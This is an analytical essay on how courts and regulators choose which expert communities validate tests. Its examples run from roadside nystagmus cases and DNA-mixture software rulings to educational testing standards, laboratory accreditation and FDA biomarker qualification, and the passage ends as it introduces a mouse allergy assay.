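The practical point about interest is a good one, because a court learns very little from the silence of a field whose members have never looked at the test. But the Arizona Supreme Court relied on Burns, the test's developer, for the claim that neurology as a whole doesn't concern itself with roadside sobriety, so Burns helped decide who would judge the test. The court also rejected the suggestion that people in highway safety are biased, reasoning that police gain nothing from arresting and transporting sober drivers.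 That gives police a reason to want few false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice false alarms or study them as sceptically as an outsider would.

Blake's side called no experts, and the court found the test generally accepted. It also accepted that trained officers could tell with reasonable accuracy whether a driver's blood alcohol was above 0.10%. But it did not let prosecutors use the result to quantify blood alcohol. They could use it to help justify an arrest, to support a chemical test that the driver disputed, or as evidence that the driver was under the influence. The court noted that nobody can check an officer's reading afterwards, that other conditions cause nystagmus, and that far more accurate chemical tests are readily available.

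### Kansas doubts the evidence

Six years later, in *State v. Witte* (1992), Kansas prosecutors argued that they didn't need to prove the test reliable because other states, including Arizona, had already accepted it. The driver, Edwin Witte, had a breath result of 0.103%, barely above the 0.10% limit, so the eye test may well have influenced the jury. The Kansas Supreme Court did its own reading and concluded that Arizona might have decided differently with the same information.

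The judges found that researchers disagreed about the angle at which the eyes start to jerk. One put it at 40 degrees for a blood alcohol level of 0.06%. Another put it at 51 degrees for 0.10%, which Burns's formula would convert to a reading slightly below zero. A third reported that 50 to 60% of sober people show the same jerking once their eyes turn more than 40 degrees. The judges also found a long list of other possible causes, including influenza, eyestrain, caffeine and aspirin. They noted that the federal researchers had held people's heads still and measured the angle with devices that officers at the roadside don't have.

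A field study from California compared officers' estimates with chemical tests. The estimates matched breath tests, which the officers ran themselves, but bore almost no relation to blood tests, which someone else analysed. A lawyer's article quoted by the Kansas court concluded that officers had "fudged" their readings to fit an answer they already knew. The pattern doesn't prove deliberate cheating, since knowing the answer can influence an honest observer too, but it is a good reason to keep officers from seeing the chemical result before making their estimates.

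Much of this may not have been new to Arizona. The appendices to the *Blake* opinion list three of the scientific papers that Kansas cited about the angle. They also quote a 1985 report of a California field trial, which concluded that using nystagmus to predict blood alcohol "does not appear to be warranted", almost word for word what Kansas quoted. The Arizona judges had apparently seen that study and given more weight to its other conclusion, that the test seemed useful at the roadside. The evidence about sober people with jerking eyes and most of the published criticism do seem to have been new.

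The California Court of Appeal later pointed out that the Kansas court had cited only legal publications against general acceptance, and had found its scientific studies second-hand, in a lawyer's article with "Voodoo Science" in the title. This is a fair criticism of *Witte* as a survey of scientific opinion. But the Kansas court held only that a trial court should hear the evidence before anyone relied on the test, and to support that it just had to show that there was a dispute.

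### California and the experience of police officers

William Leahy passed two roadside tests and failed the eye test. The trial judge let the arresting officer testify about the eye test without any scientific evidence, treating jerking eyes as a symptom like slurred speech or a red face. Prosecutors defended this partly by pointing out that police had used the test for more than 30 years.

Lucas, writing for the majority in *Leahy*, rejected the argument. Long use by police does not make a technique established, because repeated study and confirmation by scientists or trained technicians matter more. Most people know from experience that drunk people stumble, but they don't know what alcohol does to eye movements, so the eye test depends on science for its authority. Officers could describe what they saw, but they couldn't testify that scientists accept the test, or explain how strongly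 jerking eyes correlate with drinking and what else might cause the jerking.

The California majority kept *Kelly*'s requirement of acceptance by a cross-section of scientists but, unlike the Arizona court, didn't name the disciplines that count. It sent the case back for a hearing. Until the prosecution had shown this acceptance, it could not use the result against Leahy for any purpose.

Justice Baxter, who dissented from Lucas's opinion, thought the court was making a simple observation look like advanced science. Anyone can understand that an officer moved a finger and watched the driver's eyes. If police had invented the procedure and called it the "follow the finger test", he argued, nobody would have asked for scientists. He also doubted that scientists would do the further research the majority wanted, since laboratories have better ways to measure alcohol and little other use for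 the eye test.

Baxter's best argument was that officers had tested the method by using it on the road. After an arrest, police take a blood, breath or urine sample, so officers repeatedly find out whether they were right. Few experts get such regular feedback, and an officer who has stopped thousands of drivers may have learned a great deal from it.

Officers get feedback only on the people they arrest. The officer who arrested Blake had given the roadside tests more than 150 times and made six arrests. If chemical tests followed only the arrests, nobody learned how many of the other drivers were drunk, or how many had jerking eyes but no alcohol in their blood. Officers also arrest people who smell of drink and drive badly, and most of them would probably fail a chemical test whatever their eyes did. An officer could therefore be right about nearly every arrest even if the eye test added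 nothing. To measure what it adds, researchers have to run chemical tests on everyone who takes the eye test, including those who pass, as they did in the laboratory studies.

The following year, in *Joehnk*, the California Court of Appeal had the full evidence that the *Leahy* court had lacked. It defined the relevant community much as Arizona had, to include behavioural psychologists, highway safety experts, criminalists and doctors concerned with recognising intoxication. Burns was the only witness who had defined this community. The court held that its members accept the test as a useful tool alongside other signs of drunkenness. It stressed that this claim was modest, since the prosecution disavowed any estimate of blood alcohol.

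*Joehnk* also shows a problem with letting a community select itself. Philip Wagner, an emergency physician who had seen nystagmus in about 1,000 intoxicated patients, testified that nobody can tell nystagmus due to alcohol from nystagmus with other causes, and that the studies behind the police test were flawed or biased. The court gave this testimony little weight, partly because Wagner had taken no interest in the research until the defence asked for testimony. Wagner's three weeks of preparation do sound thin. But if people must already be interested in a technique to judge it, outside critics will nearly always look unqualified.

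### New York and Illinois turn to eye doctors

In *People v. Vanderlofske*, a county judge in New York defined the community far more narrowly (Pulver, 2000). The judge reasoned that optometry covers the eye's anatomy, pharmacology and related neurology, and concluded that it was the only relevant field. One optometrist, Jack Richman, testified for the prosecution. He trained officers in the test, had taken part in more than a hundred arrests that relied partly on it, and had co-written a study in which 30 police recruits correctly identified about 88% of impaired people and 87% of unimpaired people. The study defined impairment as 0.08% blood alcohol.

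Those are good results, and the study was blind. But only one witness represented the whole discipline, and that witness had a professional stake in the test. On that basis, Pulver found the test generally accepted as "a reliable indicator of intoxication". That is a stronger claim than the Arizona or California courts allowed prosecutors to make, and it relied on a narrower community of experts than either of theirs.

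The Illinois court heard seven witnesses over four days. It found that all of them had some stake in the outcome, so it gave most weight to the points on which they agreed. Two police witnesses testified that law enforcement accepts the test, one of them "universally". The Illinois Supreme Court answered that police acceptance of the test couldn't count because law enforcement is not a scientific field.

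The court chose medicine, ophthalmology and optometry instead, and thought that other fields such as neurophysiology might also be relevant. It reasoned that physiology is the underlying science, because nystagmus reveals depression of the central nervous system, and that people in these professions learn to test patients for it. This is close to saying that the source field should decide. But doctors didn't devise the six-point score, and the court left out behavioural psychology, the field of the person who did most to develop the score.

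The choice of profession affected which evidence counted. In Rubenzer's online survey of board-certified psychologists, 53 of the 64 who replied said their field did not generally accept the test. An Arizona judge would have had to take such a survey seriously, at least enough to ask whether it covered the right psychologists, but in Illinois psychology was the wrong profession to survey.

Belonging to the right profession wasn't enough to make a group's endorsement count, either. In 1993 the American Optometric Association had passed a resolution endorsing the test as valid and reliable, and the trial judge called this "compelling evidence" of consensus. The Illinois Supreme Court gave it no weight. The association exists partly to lobby for optometrists, and nobody could say how many of its 36,000 members had voted or whether they had debated the science. The court noted that the resolution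 also urged optometrists to become "professional consultants" on the test, which suggested an interest in new paid work more than a considered scientific opinion.

### Defining the purpose first

The two sides in Illinois argued about different questions. The defence argued that people can fail the test below the legal limit, and the prosecution replied that it had charged the driver, Joanne McKown, with being under the influence, not with exceeding a limit. The court concluded that judges must define what a scientific principle is being used for at trial before they can ask whether scientists accept it.

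The court then accepted the test for a limited purpose. A failed test can show that a driver has probably drunk alcohol and may be impaired as a result, much as the smell of drink or an empty bottle in the car can. Prosecutors are not allowed to connect the score to any particular blood alcohol level. This limit seems about right given the court's evidence, because it left out exactly the claims on which the experts disagreed.

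The Kansas Supreme Court considered a stronger claim and reached the opposite result in *City of Wichita v. Molitor* (2015). The driver had shown all six signs of impairment on the eye test but passed the other two roadside tests. More than two decades after *Witte*, the state had still not proved the eye test reliable in any Kansas court. The judges therefore gave it no more credibility than "a Ouija Board or a Magic 8 Ball" and refused to let it support even "reasonable suspicion", the low standard an officer had to meet before asking for a preliminary breath test.

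The comparison is unfair because nystagmus, unlike a Ouija board, is connected with alcohol. The court's better argument was that driving after a drink is legal. An officer needed reason to suspect an *unlawful* amount, and a sign that can appear after two beers may not provide it. Much of the disagreement between Illinois and Kansas about the test's standing comes from what each court wanted the test to show. Under *City of Leawood v. Puccinelli* (2018), an officer in Kansas may still testify about how a driver behaved during the eye test, such as whether the driver could follow simple instructions, but may not report the result.

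North Carolina's supreme court ruled in 1998 that officers could not testify about the test without evidence of its reliability. According to the UNC School of Government, the legislature responded by amending the rules so that prosecutors no longer had to prove the test was reliable. Legislators, rather than scientists or judges, therefore settled the legal question, and they did so without adding any evidence about the test.

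### Running the test properly

None of these courts required a doctor to give the test at the roadside. Pulver compared learning the eye test to learning CPR, which people without medical training do all the time. The Illinois court wanted scientists to validate the test but let trained officers administer it. It compared the officer to an accident investigator, who can use physics to work out a car's speed without being a physicist, provided that physicists accept the principles.

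Training was a weak point, though. Citek acknowledged that an officer could pass the standard written exam while getting every question about the eye test wrong, because only 4 of the 20 questions concerned it and the pass mark was 16. Officers also had to demonstrate the test at a live workshop. Ronald Henson, a former police officer who testified for the defence, said that Illinois spent about one hour teaching officers the eye test. He estimated from videotapes of arrests that officers performed it properly only 1 time in 100. His estimate is only one witness's opinion, but even a much lower error rate would matter, because witnesses for both sides said that results are unreliable when officers depart from the protocol.

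McKown's own test was done badly. After her car hit three motorcycles, an officer named Klatt examined her eyes while she was in a hospital bed, although the federal manual requires the person to stand. In testimony, Klatt didn't mention checking for equal pupils or equal tracking, and confused two of the clues. The court had set aside the police witnesses' views on scientific acceptance, but they were well placed to judge whether an officer had performed the test properly. Antonio Lebron, a state police sergeant who had trained recruits in the test, read Klatt's testimony and agreed that Klatt had not followed the standards. The court accepted the eye test for Illinois, but it reversed McKown's conviction and ordered a new trial because prosecutors had not shown that Klatt performed the test properly.

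## What happens when one test draws on several fields?

With the eye test, courts mostly argued about which profession should judge a single claim. DNA evidence, which reached American courtrooms in the late 1980s, involved at least two claims. Prosecutors said that the suspect's DNA matched DNA from the crime scene, and that hardly anyone else's would have matched. Molecular biologists could judge the first claim. The second depends on how common genetic variants are in different groups of people, which population geneticists study.

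### A match and how rare it is

Molecular biologists largely accepted the laboratory method, which compared the lengths of DNA fragments from a few places on the genome where people tend to differ. To estimate how rare a profile was, the laboratory looked up how common each variant was and multiplied the frequencies. If a profile has four variants and 1 person in 10 carries each, the estimate is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

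Multiplying the four frequencies is correct only if having one variant makes a person no more likely to have the others. Suppose the population has two equally large groups that rarely intermarry. In the first group, 20% of people carry each variant, and in the second nobody does. Each variant still has an overall frequency of 10%, so the laboratory would still report 1 in 10,000. But 1 in 625 people in the first group carry all four variants, so the frequency in the whole population is 1 in 1,250, eight times the reported figure. If the crime took place in a town where nearly everyone belongs to the first group, the right figure is close to 1 in 625.

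In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued in the journal *Science* that real populations had this problem. Laboratories used broad categories such as "Caucasian" and "Hispanic", which contain subgroups whose members tend to marry each other. Two other geneticists, Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd, replied in the same issue that the effect was small in practice.

In *People v. Barney* (1992), California's Court of Appeal found that scientists accepted the laboratory steps of DNA matching but not the multiplication used to estimate how rare a match was. It held the evidence inadmissible because a match means little to a jury that doesn't know how many other people would match. Doubts in one discipline were enough to keep out evidence that rested partly on the accepted methods of another. That seems right, since the jury needed both the match and the estimate of its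 rarity to be correct.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a deliberately cautious rule in 1992. For each variant, laboratories would use the highest frequency found in any population, or a fixed minimum if that was higher. In the example, they would use 20% for all four variants and report 1 in 625. Many population geneticists disliked this "ceiling principle", but it let a court accept a figure without deciding who was right about subgroups.

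By 1996 researchers had data from many more populations. A second committee, led by the population geneticist James Crow, dropped the ceiling and recommended multiplication with a small correction for subgroups. It thought the result would usually be accurate to within a factor of ten, and few juries would care whether 1 in 100 million people or 1 in 10 million has a given profile. California's supreme court accepted a version of the ceiling in *People v. Venegas* (1998) and ordinary multiplication in *People v. Soto* (1999).

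### Mixed samples and the likelihood ratio

Several people may leave DNA on the same gun or ski mask. At each place on the genome that laboratories examine, a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. A mixture from three people can therefore show up to six alleles, or fewer if they share some. When there is very little DNA, a real allele may fail to appear ("drop-out") or a stray fragment may add an extra one ("drop-in"). The laboratory's copying process also leaves small false signals next to the real ones. An analyst often can't tell how many people contributed, let alone which alleles belong to whom.

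*Probabilistic genotyping* software handles this by modelling how such errors arise and weighing the combinations of profiles that could have produced the data. Its main output is a *likelihood ratio*. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* defines this as the probability of the observations if the prosecution's account is true, divided by their probability if the defence's account is true. Suppose the laboratory would get these data 8 times in 1,000 if the suspect contributed to the mixture, and 2 times in a million if an unrelated stranger did. The likelihood ratio is then 0.008 divided by 0.000002, or 4,000.

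The odds that the suspect's DNA is in the mixture also depend on the odds before the test, so they are not necessarily 4,000 to 1. If any of about 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, the odds before the test were roughly 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 4,000 gives 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. Other evidence could make the starting odds much higher.

A thermometer's maker can compare its reading with a known temperature. For a likelihood ratio, the regulator points out, there is no "true" value to compare with. It therefore asks for three kinds of evidence:

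1. The model is an acceptable description of how DNA mixtures behave in the laboratory.
2. The software gives large ratios for people known to have contributed to a sample and small ones for people known not to have.
3. The software calculates correctly what the model says it should, even for samples where nobody knows the truth.

A geneticist is well placed to judge the first, and a statistician can judge whether the results in the second are good enough. The third is mostly for software engineers. The regulator suggests, among other things, having separate programmers write the same calculation in two programming languages and checking whether the answers agree. The regulator also warns in its guidance that testing finished software can't by itself ensure that it is fit for purpose, and that developers need a quality framework while they write it.

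### The source code in *Pickett*

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett took as he fled. Some of the DNA was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to both items.

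Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code and records of its design, testing and known bugs. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert, said the code was a trade secret and that its length, about 170,000 lines, would take a person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The company offered to let the defence inspect the code under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for a breach. The trial judge refused the defence's request for fuller access.

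In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code and related records of novel genotyping software, under a protective order, before the judge rules on reliability. At the time, New Jersey's criminal courts still judged scientific evidence by whether the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. The appeals court said that more than one community might be relevant, and that computer science was one of the disciplines behind TrueAllele, the software in the case. A judge should therefore ask whether the method is scientifically valid and whether the code carries it out correctly.

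The court found the existing evidence for TrueAllele too dependent on the company, though it did not decide whether the program was reliable. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies and had given professional guidance on the seventh. None of the studies examined whether the code correctly implemented the published method. Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of the code. The judges described some of the rulings admitting the program as a "house of cards" because those rulings relied on an early decision that hadn't mentioned Perlin's part in the studies.

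The judges had a good example in the Forensic Statistical Tool, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. When outsiders obtained its code, they found that it dropped some places on the genome from the calculation without notifying the user. This step was not in the published method, so a geneticist who read every paper about the program would still have missed it.

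The opinion also shows why statisticians are needed, because it contains two mistakes that reading the source code would not correct. It describes a likelihood ratio as comparing the probability that the defendant contributed DNA with the probability that someone else did, which is the mistake the 29% example was meant to prevent. A footnote also describes the ratio as comparing the probability of guilt with a presumption of innocence, but even certainty that someone's DNA is on a gun would not establish guilt.

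### *Caneiro* and whose software standards count

Four years later a New Jersey judge had to decide whether a rival program, STRmix, was reliable. Government forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia had developed it. Prosecutors wanted to use its results at the trial of Paul Caneiro, who was charged with murdering his brother, sister-in-law, niece and nephew in November 2018. The hearing on STRmix took twelve days, with seven experts for the prosecution and five for the defence. By then New Jersey had replaced the general acceptance test in criminal cases with a broader one like that in *Daubert*.

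Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, admitted the evidence. He agreed that forensic DNA analysis and computer science were both relevant, but held that software standards vary with the community that uses the software, so he applied those standards as "distilled and implemented in the DNA community". His main source was a set of recommendations from a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics. Michael Coble, a prosecution witness, had chaired the commission. According to the recommendations, examining source code is not a useful way to establish facts in court, but developers should make it available if the legal system requests it.

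In effect, the court recognised two communities but let one decide what the other required. The judge had reasons for this. A standard textbook on software engineering says no set of methods suits every kind of program, and one of the defence's own experts agreed that the best-known general standard, IEEE 1012, was not mandatory for STRmix. But a voluntary standard can still represent what software engineers accept as good practice, and both the defence experts and the program's creators thought STRmix should meet IEEE 1012.

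Part of the disagreement came from different meanings of the word "validation". In software engineering, it means checking that a program meets the needs of its intended users, while "verification" means checking that it meets its written specification. Forensic DNA laboratories use "validation" to mean testing a program on samples whose contributors they know, to learn how accurate it is and where it stops working. STRmix could therefore have a long record of validation by laboratories and still not meet the software engineering definition.

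The defence also argued that STRmix should count as safety-critical, like aircraft software, because someone could lose their liberty over a wrong result. Lemieux answered that a brake failure causes a crash at once, whereas a DNA result can do harm only after an expert has explained it to a jury and faced cross-examination. That difference is real, but a jury can't notice a wrong calculation unless an expert has found it.

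A jury convicted Caneiro on all 15 counts in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Paul Caneiro found guilty of murder in New Jersey trial over deaths*. Court TV's *Judge calls Paul Caneiro a 'manipulative, cold-blooded killer' at sentencing* (2026) reports that he received life in prison that May.

Most other courts have ruled the same way. In August 2025, a New York defendant requested a hearing on whether scientists accept STRmix for DNA mixtures that may come from five or more people, and Judge Karen Gopee denied it. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Admissibility* lists a July 2025 ruling in which a Hawaii court admitted the company's program, but the list may omit unfavorable rulings because a vendor has little reason to publicize them.

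*United States v. Ortiz*, decided by a federal court in California in 2024, was an exception. The defendant conceded that STRmix was sound in principle but argued that nobody had shown it worked on the sample in this case. The analyst's best estimate was five contributors, but she could not rule out six. The court held that the program's limit was five and excluded the result, without having to choose between geneticists and programmers.

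### Reading code or testing known samples

STRmix's developers say that testing the program on known samples reveals more than reading its code does. John Buckleton, one of its creators, testified that they had run over nine billion comparisons between DNA mixtures and people who had not contributed to them. Programs like STRmix can fail on one unusual input while working correctly on similar ones. Someone reading the code may never think of that input, but massive testing is more likely to include it. Even the defence expert Mats Heimdahl wrote that reviewers mostly find such errors by luck.

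In *Pickett*, Heimdahl and another computer scientist, Jeanna Matthews, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If a program can fail on isolated inputs, correct answers on the tested samples don't guarantee a correct answer on the next one.

The record supports both methods. The Appellate Division initially suggested that access to STRmix's code had revealed its errors, but later conceded that testing had found them first. In *Caneiro*, Lemieux wrote that tests on known samples had uncovered every coding error so far. But he also described a California laboratory scientist who found three by recalculating the program's output by hand, which is closer to the regulator's third kind of evidence. Laboratory validation of the New York program missed a problem that was visible in the code.

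Caneiro's experts found no bugs in STRmix, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. One had three days with the code and ran into technical problems that he didn't ask the developers to solve. The other, Paul Martin, called the code "quite good" but said he was forming a general impression, not looking for bugs.

Researchers also learn little about the largest likelihood ratios from tests on known samples. According to Coble, only about 1 in *x* non-contributors should get a likelihood ratio above *x*. For a ratio of 1,000, researchers can test a few hundred thousand non-contributors and see whether roughly 1 in 1,000 exceed it. But STRmix gave a ratio of 470 sextillion, or 470 followed by 21 zeros, for a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home. Nobody can run enough tests to check that figure directly, so its exact size depends on the model and the code. A jury would still need some reason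 to believe that the true figure is very large, even if it might reasonably treat a trillion and a sextillion alike.

There was such a reason for the jeans, because police scientists had analysed them by hand in 2018 and found DNA consistent with the same person in five places. Lemieux thought it hard to imagine a better demonstration of reliability. The hand analysis is good evidence for that result, but the software is least needed for samples clear enough to analyse by hand. Lemieux also found that every output can be independently checked because STRmix writes out each step, but the Forensic Science Regulator considers manual calculation effectively impracticable for the more complex mixtures.

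### The President's science advisers and their critics

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, marks on bullets and DNA. Its co-chair, the geneticist Eric Lander, had been an early critic of forensic DNA testing. PCAST wanted studies in which researchers know the right answers and count the method's errors, with some of the studies done by people who had not developed the method. It held that long experience and good professional practice could not replace this evidence.

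For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST asked for "black-box" studies, which give examiners samples of known origin without revealing the answers. It found two suitable fingerprint studies. One suggested that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, and the other suggested 1 in 18. It found only one suitable firearms study and wanted more. Courts do not have to follow the report, and Lemieux admitted a firearms examiner's testimony in Caneiro's case in August 2025.

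Forensic practitioners objected that PCAST had no working forensic examiners, but Lemieux mistakenly called it a committee of forensic scientists in the DNA ruling. The FBI said the report had overlooked published studies that seemed to meet the report's own criteria, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations.

In a longer reply in January 2021, the department argued that comparing patterns is not part of metrology, the science of measurement, because examiners observe and judge features instead of measuring them. It also denied that validation must follow a single set of design rules, or that only black-box studies can establish error rates. It said that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

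The last point is strong. In one study Lemieux cites, 1.35% of non-contributors across all mixtures got a ratio that pointed towards them, but for four-person mixtures, 2.76% did. An overall rate would mislead a jury about a difficult sample. The argument about metrology is weaker, because someone can count an examiner's wrong answers whether or not the examiner was measuring anything.

PCAST thought published evidence supported some genotyping programs for DNA mixtures of up to three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and it expected this range to grow. STRmix's developers then worked with 31 laboratories on a study of 2,825 mixtures from three to six people. In 2,293 of them, at least one person had contributed less than 20%. Buckleton asked PCAST to acknowledge that the range had expanded, and testified that PCAST did not reply.

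The study provided the additional data requested but did not meet the request for outsiders. The Monmouth County Prosecutor (2025) defended this by asking, "If not them, then who?" A defence expert had estimated that evaluating the data from just one laboratory in the case would take another six to eight months, and few independent scientists have that much time for someone else's program.

New Jersey's judges disagree about whether the laboratories count as independent. The *Pickett* court thought law enforcement laboratories had an interest in keeping a program in use. Lemieux compared their analysts to office workers whose employer has installed new software, with no personal reason to hide its faults. That comparison may be right for an analyst trying the program for the first time, but a laboratory that has used it in hundreds of cases would have to reopen them if it found a serious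 error.

Some of the work, however, is small enough for outsiders to do. A student at a Texas university, working without the developers, ran DNA data from some laboratories through STRmix using other laboratories' settings. The likelihood ratios changed, but among those above 50, fewer than 0.05% changed enough to give a different or misleading conclusion.

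## How do standards bodies decide who validates a test used in a new setting?

Laboratories were already using a DNA program when the New Jersey judges had to decide who should have checked it. Standards bodies and regulators try to decide who should check a test before it is used. Under their rules for tests as different as school exams and checks for kidney damage, approval for one use does not carry over to another, a point that courts often struggled with. The rules differ on who should review the evidence for the new use, and those for school and psychological tests don't require an outside reviewer.

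### School and psychological tests

Three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Validity* chapter of the 2014 edition divides validation between a test's developer and its user. The developer has to provide evidence for the uses it recommends, and the user has to judge whether that evidence holds in the user's own setting. A user who wants to interpret scores in a way nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

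Suppose a publisher has shown that pupils who score well on its maths test also do well in an advanced course. A school district buys the test to place pupils in that course, then decides to use the scores to evaluate teachers too. The publisher's evidence doesn't help much here, because a teacher whose pupils arrived well prepared would get good scores without teaching them much. The district has to show that the scores reflect teaching. The publisher has the smaller duty of warning districts if it knows they tend to misuse the test this way.

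The user also has to check that the questions suit the new purpose. A test that compares states can include topics that some schools don't teach, since policymakers may want to know what schools neglect. The same test would be an unfair graduation exam for pupils who weren't taught those topics.

Under the Standards, nobody has to approve the district's justification. Nitko's *Using a Mental Measurements Yearbook Review and Other Materials* recommends reading published reviews of a test and forming a committee that includes people who will use and interpret the results. This puts the field deploying the test in charge, but that field may not have the skills. According to the education magazine Kappan, there are too few measurement experts to meet the demand. Users may also lack access to what they need to check. The publisher's description of the 2014 *Standards for educational and psychological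 testing* mentions a tension between secret scoring algorithms and users' need to evaluate them, much the same problem as with TrueAllele's source code.

The Standards don't specify which profession should judge a test, but they say that when validation relies partly on expert judges, the developer or user should explain why it chose that type of expert. It should also describe how it selected the judges, their qualifications, whether they worked independently and how far they agreed. Several courts that ruled on the roadside eye test would have found it hard to justify their choice of experts, since they relied on the test's developer to say which experts counted.

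Some specialists think the Standards combine two tasks that should be separate. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that supporting what a score means and defending how it is used have different aims and need different methods. If that is right, maths and testing specialists could establish that a score reflects skill in algebra, but the district would still have to separately defend using it to judge teachers. For a borrowed test, experts from the source field could then validate what the score means without having the authority to approve every later use.

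### Laboratory methods

Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory that follows a published standard method as written only has to *verify* it, by showing that its own staff and equipment can perform it properly. A laboratory that invents a method, modifies a standard one or uses a standard one outside its intended scope must *validate* it, by showing that it works for the purpose at hand. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, explains this rule in *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods*.

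Someone asked European Accreditation whether a laboratory could use a water-testing standard to test fuels or salted peanuts. It answered that the laboratory could not describe this simply as the standard method, and would have to call it an in-house method "adapted from" or "based on" the standard.

The label matters because a customer who sees the name of a well-known standard will assume that its committee validated the method for peanuts. If the method was designed to measure salt in water, for example, the fat in peanuts might interfere. The laboratory can test this without the committee's permission by adding a known amount of salt to ground peanuts and checking whether the method detects all of it.

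An accreditation body acts as the reviewer and sends assessors to examine the laboratory's competence. The laboratory's scope of accreditation must show the limits of what the assessors examined, so a customer can check whether it covers a particular food, such as peanuts. If the published standard later changes, the laboratory needs to seek a change to its accreditation. The borrowing field therefore does the validation and an outsider checks it, while the source field has no formal role unless an assessor happens to come from it.

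### Qualification for a context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally includes the context of use in its decisions. Drug developers rely on *biomarkers*, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as a protein that leaks into urine when the kidneys are damaged. A company can persuade the FDA to accept a biomarker for one drug, or anyone can ask the agency to "qualify" it for a stated context of use. Once it is qualified, any drug developer may rely on it in that context without resubmitting the evidence.

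The FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) sets out three stages. The applicant, often a consortium of companies and researchers, first sends a letter of intent that describes the tool, the need for it and the proposed context of use. The applicant then submits a plan that lists the existing data, the gaps and the studies that would fill them, followed by a final package with the results of those studies. The FDA aims to review the three submissions in 3, 6 and 10 months, respectively.

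At each stage, FDA experts, sometimes joined by outside experts, assess the science and make a recommendation. A committee of scientists and senior medical officers then decides. Anyone who wants a different context of use has to start again with a new letter of intent. The FDA can withdraw a qualification if new information casts doubt on it.

### From rats to healthy volunteers

Tests for kidney damage show how much can change when a test moves from one subject to another. The usual blood test, which measures creatinine, is neither sensitive nor specific for kidney injury. In April 2008, FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* accepted seven urine biomarkers for detecting sudden kidney damage from drugs in rats. Researchers could check the biomarkers against the rats' kidneys under a microscope, and some of the biomarkers did better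 than the standard blood tests.

The data on the nephrotoxicity biomarkers came from a limited number of compounds, and reviewers were uncertain how useful the biomarkers would be in a broader context, according to FDA's *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers*. The agency did not qualify them for routinely monitoring patients, even though considerable human data already existed for some.

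In July 2015 a consortium applied to use six urine biomarkers in people, including three of the seven from the rat decision. It combined them into a single score. For each person, researchers divide the new level of each biomarker by the level before treatment, after adjusting for how concentrated the urine is. They then multiply the six ratios and take the sixth root:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆)^(1/6)

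If nothing changes, the score is 1. If one biomarker rises 64-fold and the other five stay the same, the score is only 2, because the sixth root of 64 is 2. A combined score can thus hide a large change in one biomarker. This is presumably one reason the FDA recommends following up any marked rise separately. Researchers average the scores across everyone who received the same dose and compare the result with a threshold derived from healthy people.

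The evidence came from two studies. One measured normal variation in 76 healthy volunteers who took no drug. The other involved 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Most had received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can harm the kidneys, and 13 of them had clinical signs of kidney injury from treatment.

According to Blank and Thompson (2016) in *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*, the FDA's statistician found that the scores of patients with kidney injury did not differ substantially from those of the other patients. As a group, the patients also scored outside the healthy range even before treatment. The patient study therefore gave little reason to think that the score detects injury in people.

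Blank and Thompson, both physicians at the FDA, responded by narrowing the claim so that a high score would mean only that a group differs from healthy volunteers, which should prompt further investigation. They supported qualification on those terms because animal studies and other research suggested that the individual biomarkers were useful, and because doctors would still run the standard kidney tests. They also noted that the consortium was already running studies that could justify a broader qualification if they succeeded.

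The FDA's *Qualification Determination Letter* (2018) approved the score for use alongside standard tests to help detect kidney injury in healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials, the first trials of a drug in people. The approval applies only when there is already concern that the drug may harm the kidneys. The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* adds that the score is not qualified for monitoring individual patients. These limits seem sensible, but the letter restored the reference to detecting injury that Blank and Thompson had wanted to avoid, and their wording fits the evidence better.

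FDA's *Reviews* lists separate clinical, pharmacological and statistical reviews of this test, and a review of its laboratory measurements. The reviewers looked for different faults, so a kidney specialist could have found the proposal's biology plausible and missed the problem that the statistician found in the patient data.

The agency has since qualified an AI-based tool, AIM-NASH, which scores images of liver biopsies for signs of a severe fatty liver disease. Pathologists review each image before accepting or rejecting the scores. According to FDA (2025), scores produced with the tool's help agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' scores did. The European Medicines Agency and the applicant agreed on a similarly specific context of use, which describes the tool as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Pathologists, the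 experts from the source field, thus provide both the standard for comparison and a check on every result.

### A mouse test for skin allergy

Toxicologists long tested whether chemicals cause skin allergies by exposing guinea pigs to them repeatedly and looking for redness and swelling. *The Local Lymph Node Assay ICCVAM Test Method Submission* notes that these readings are subjective and that coloured or irritating chemicals make them harder to interpret. It proposes a mouse test that Ian Kimber and colleagues first described in 1986.

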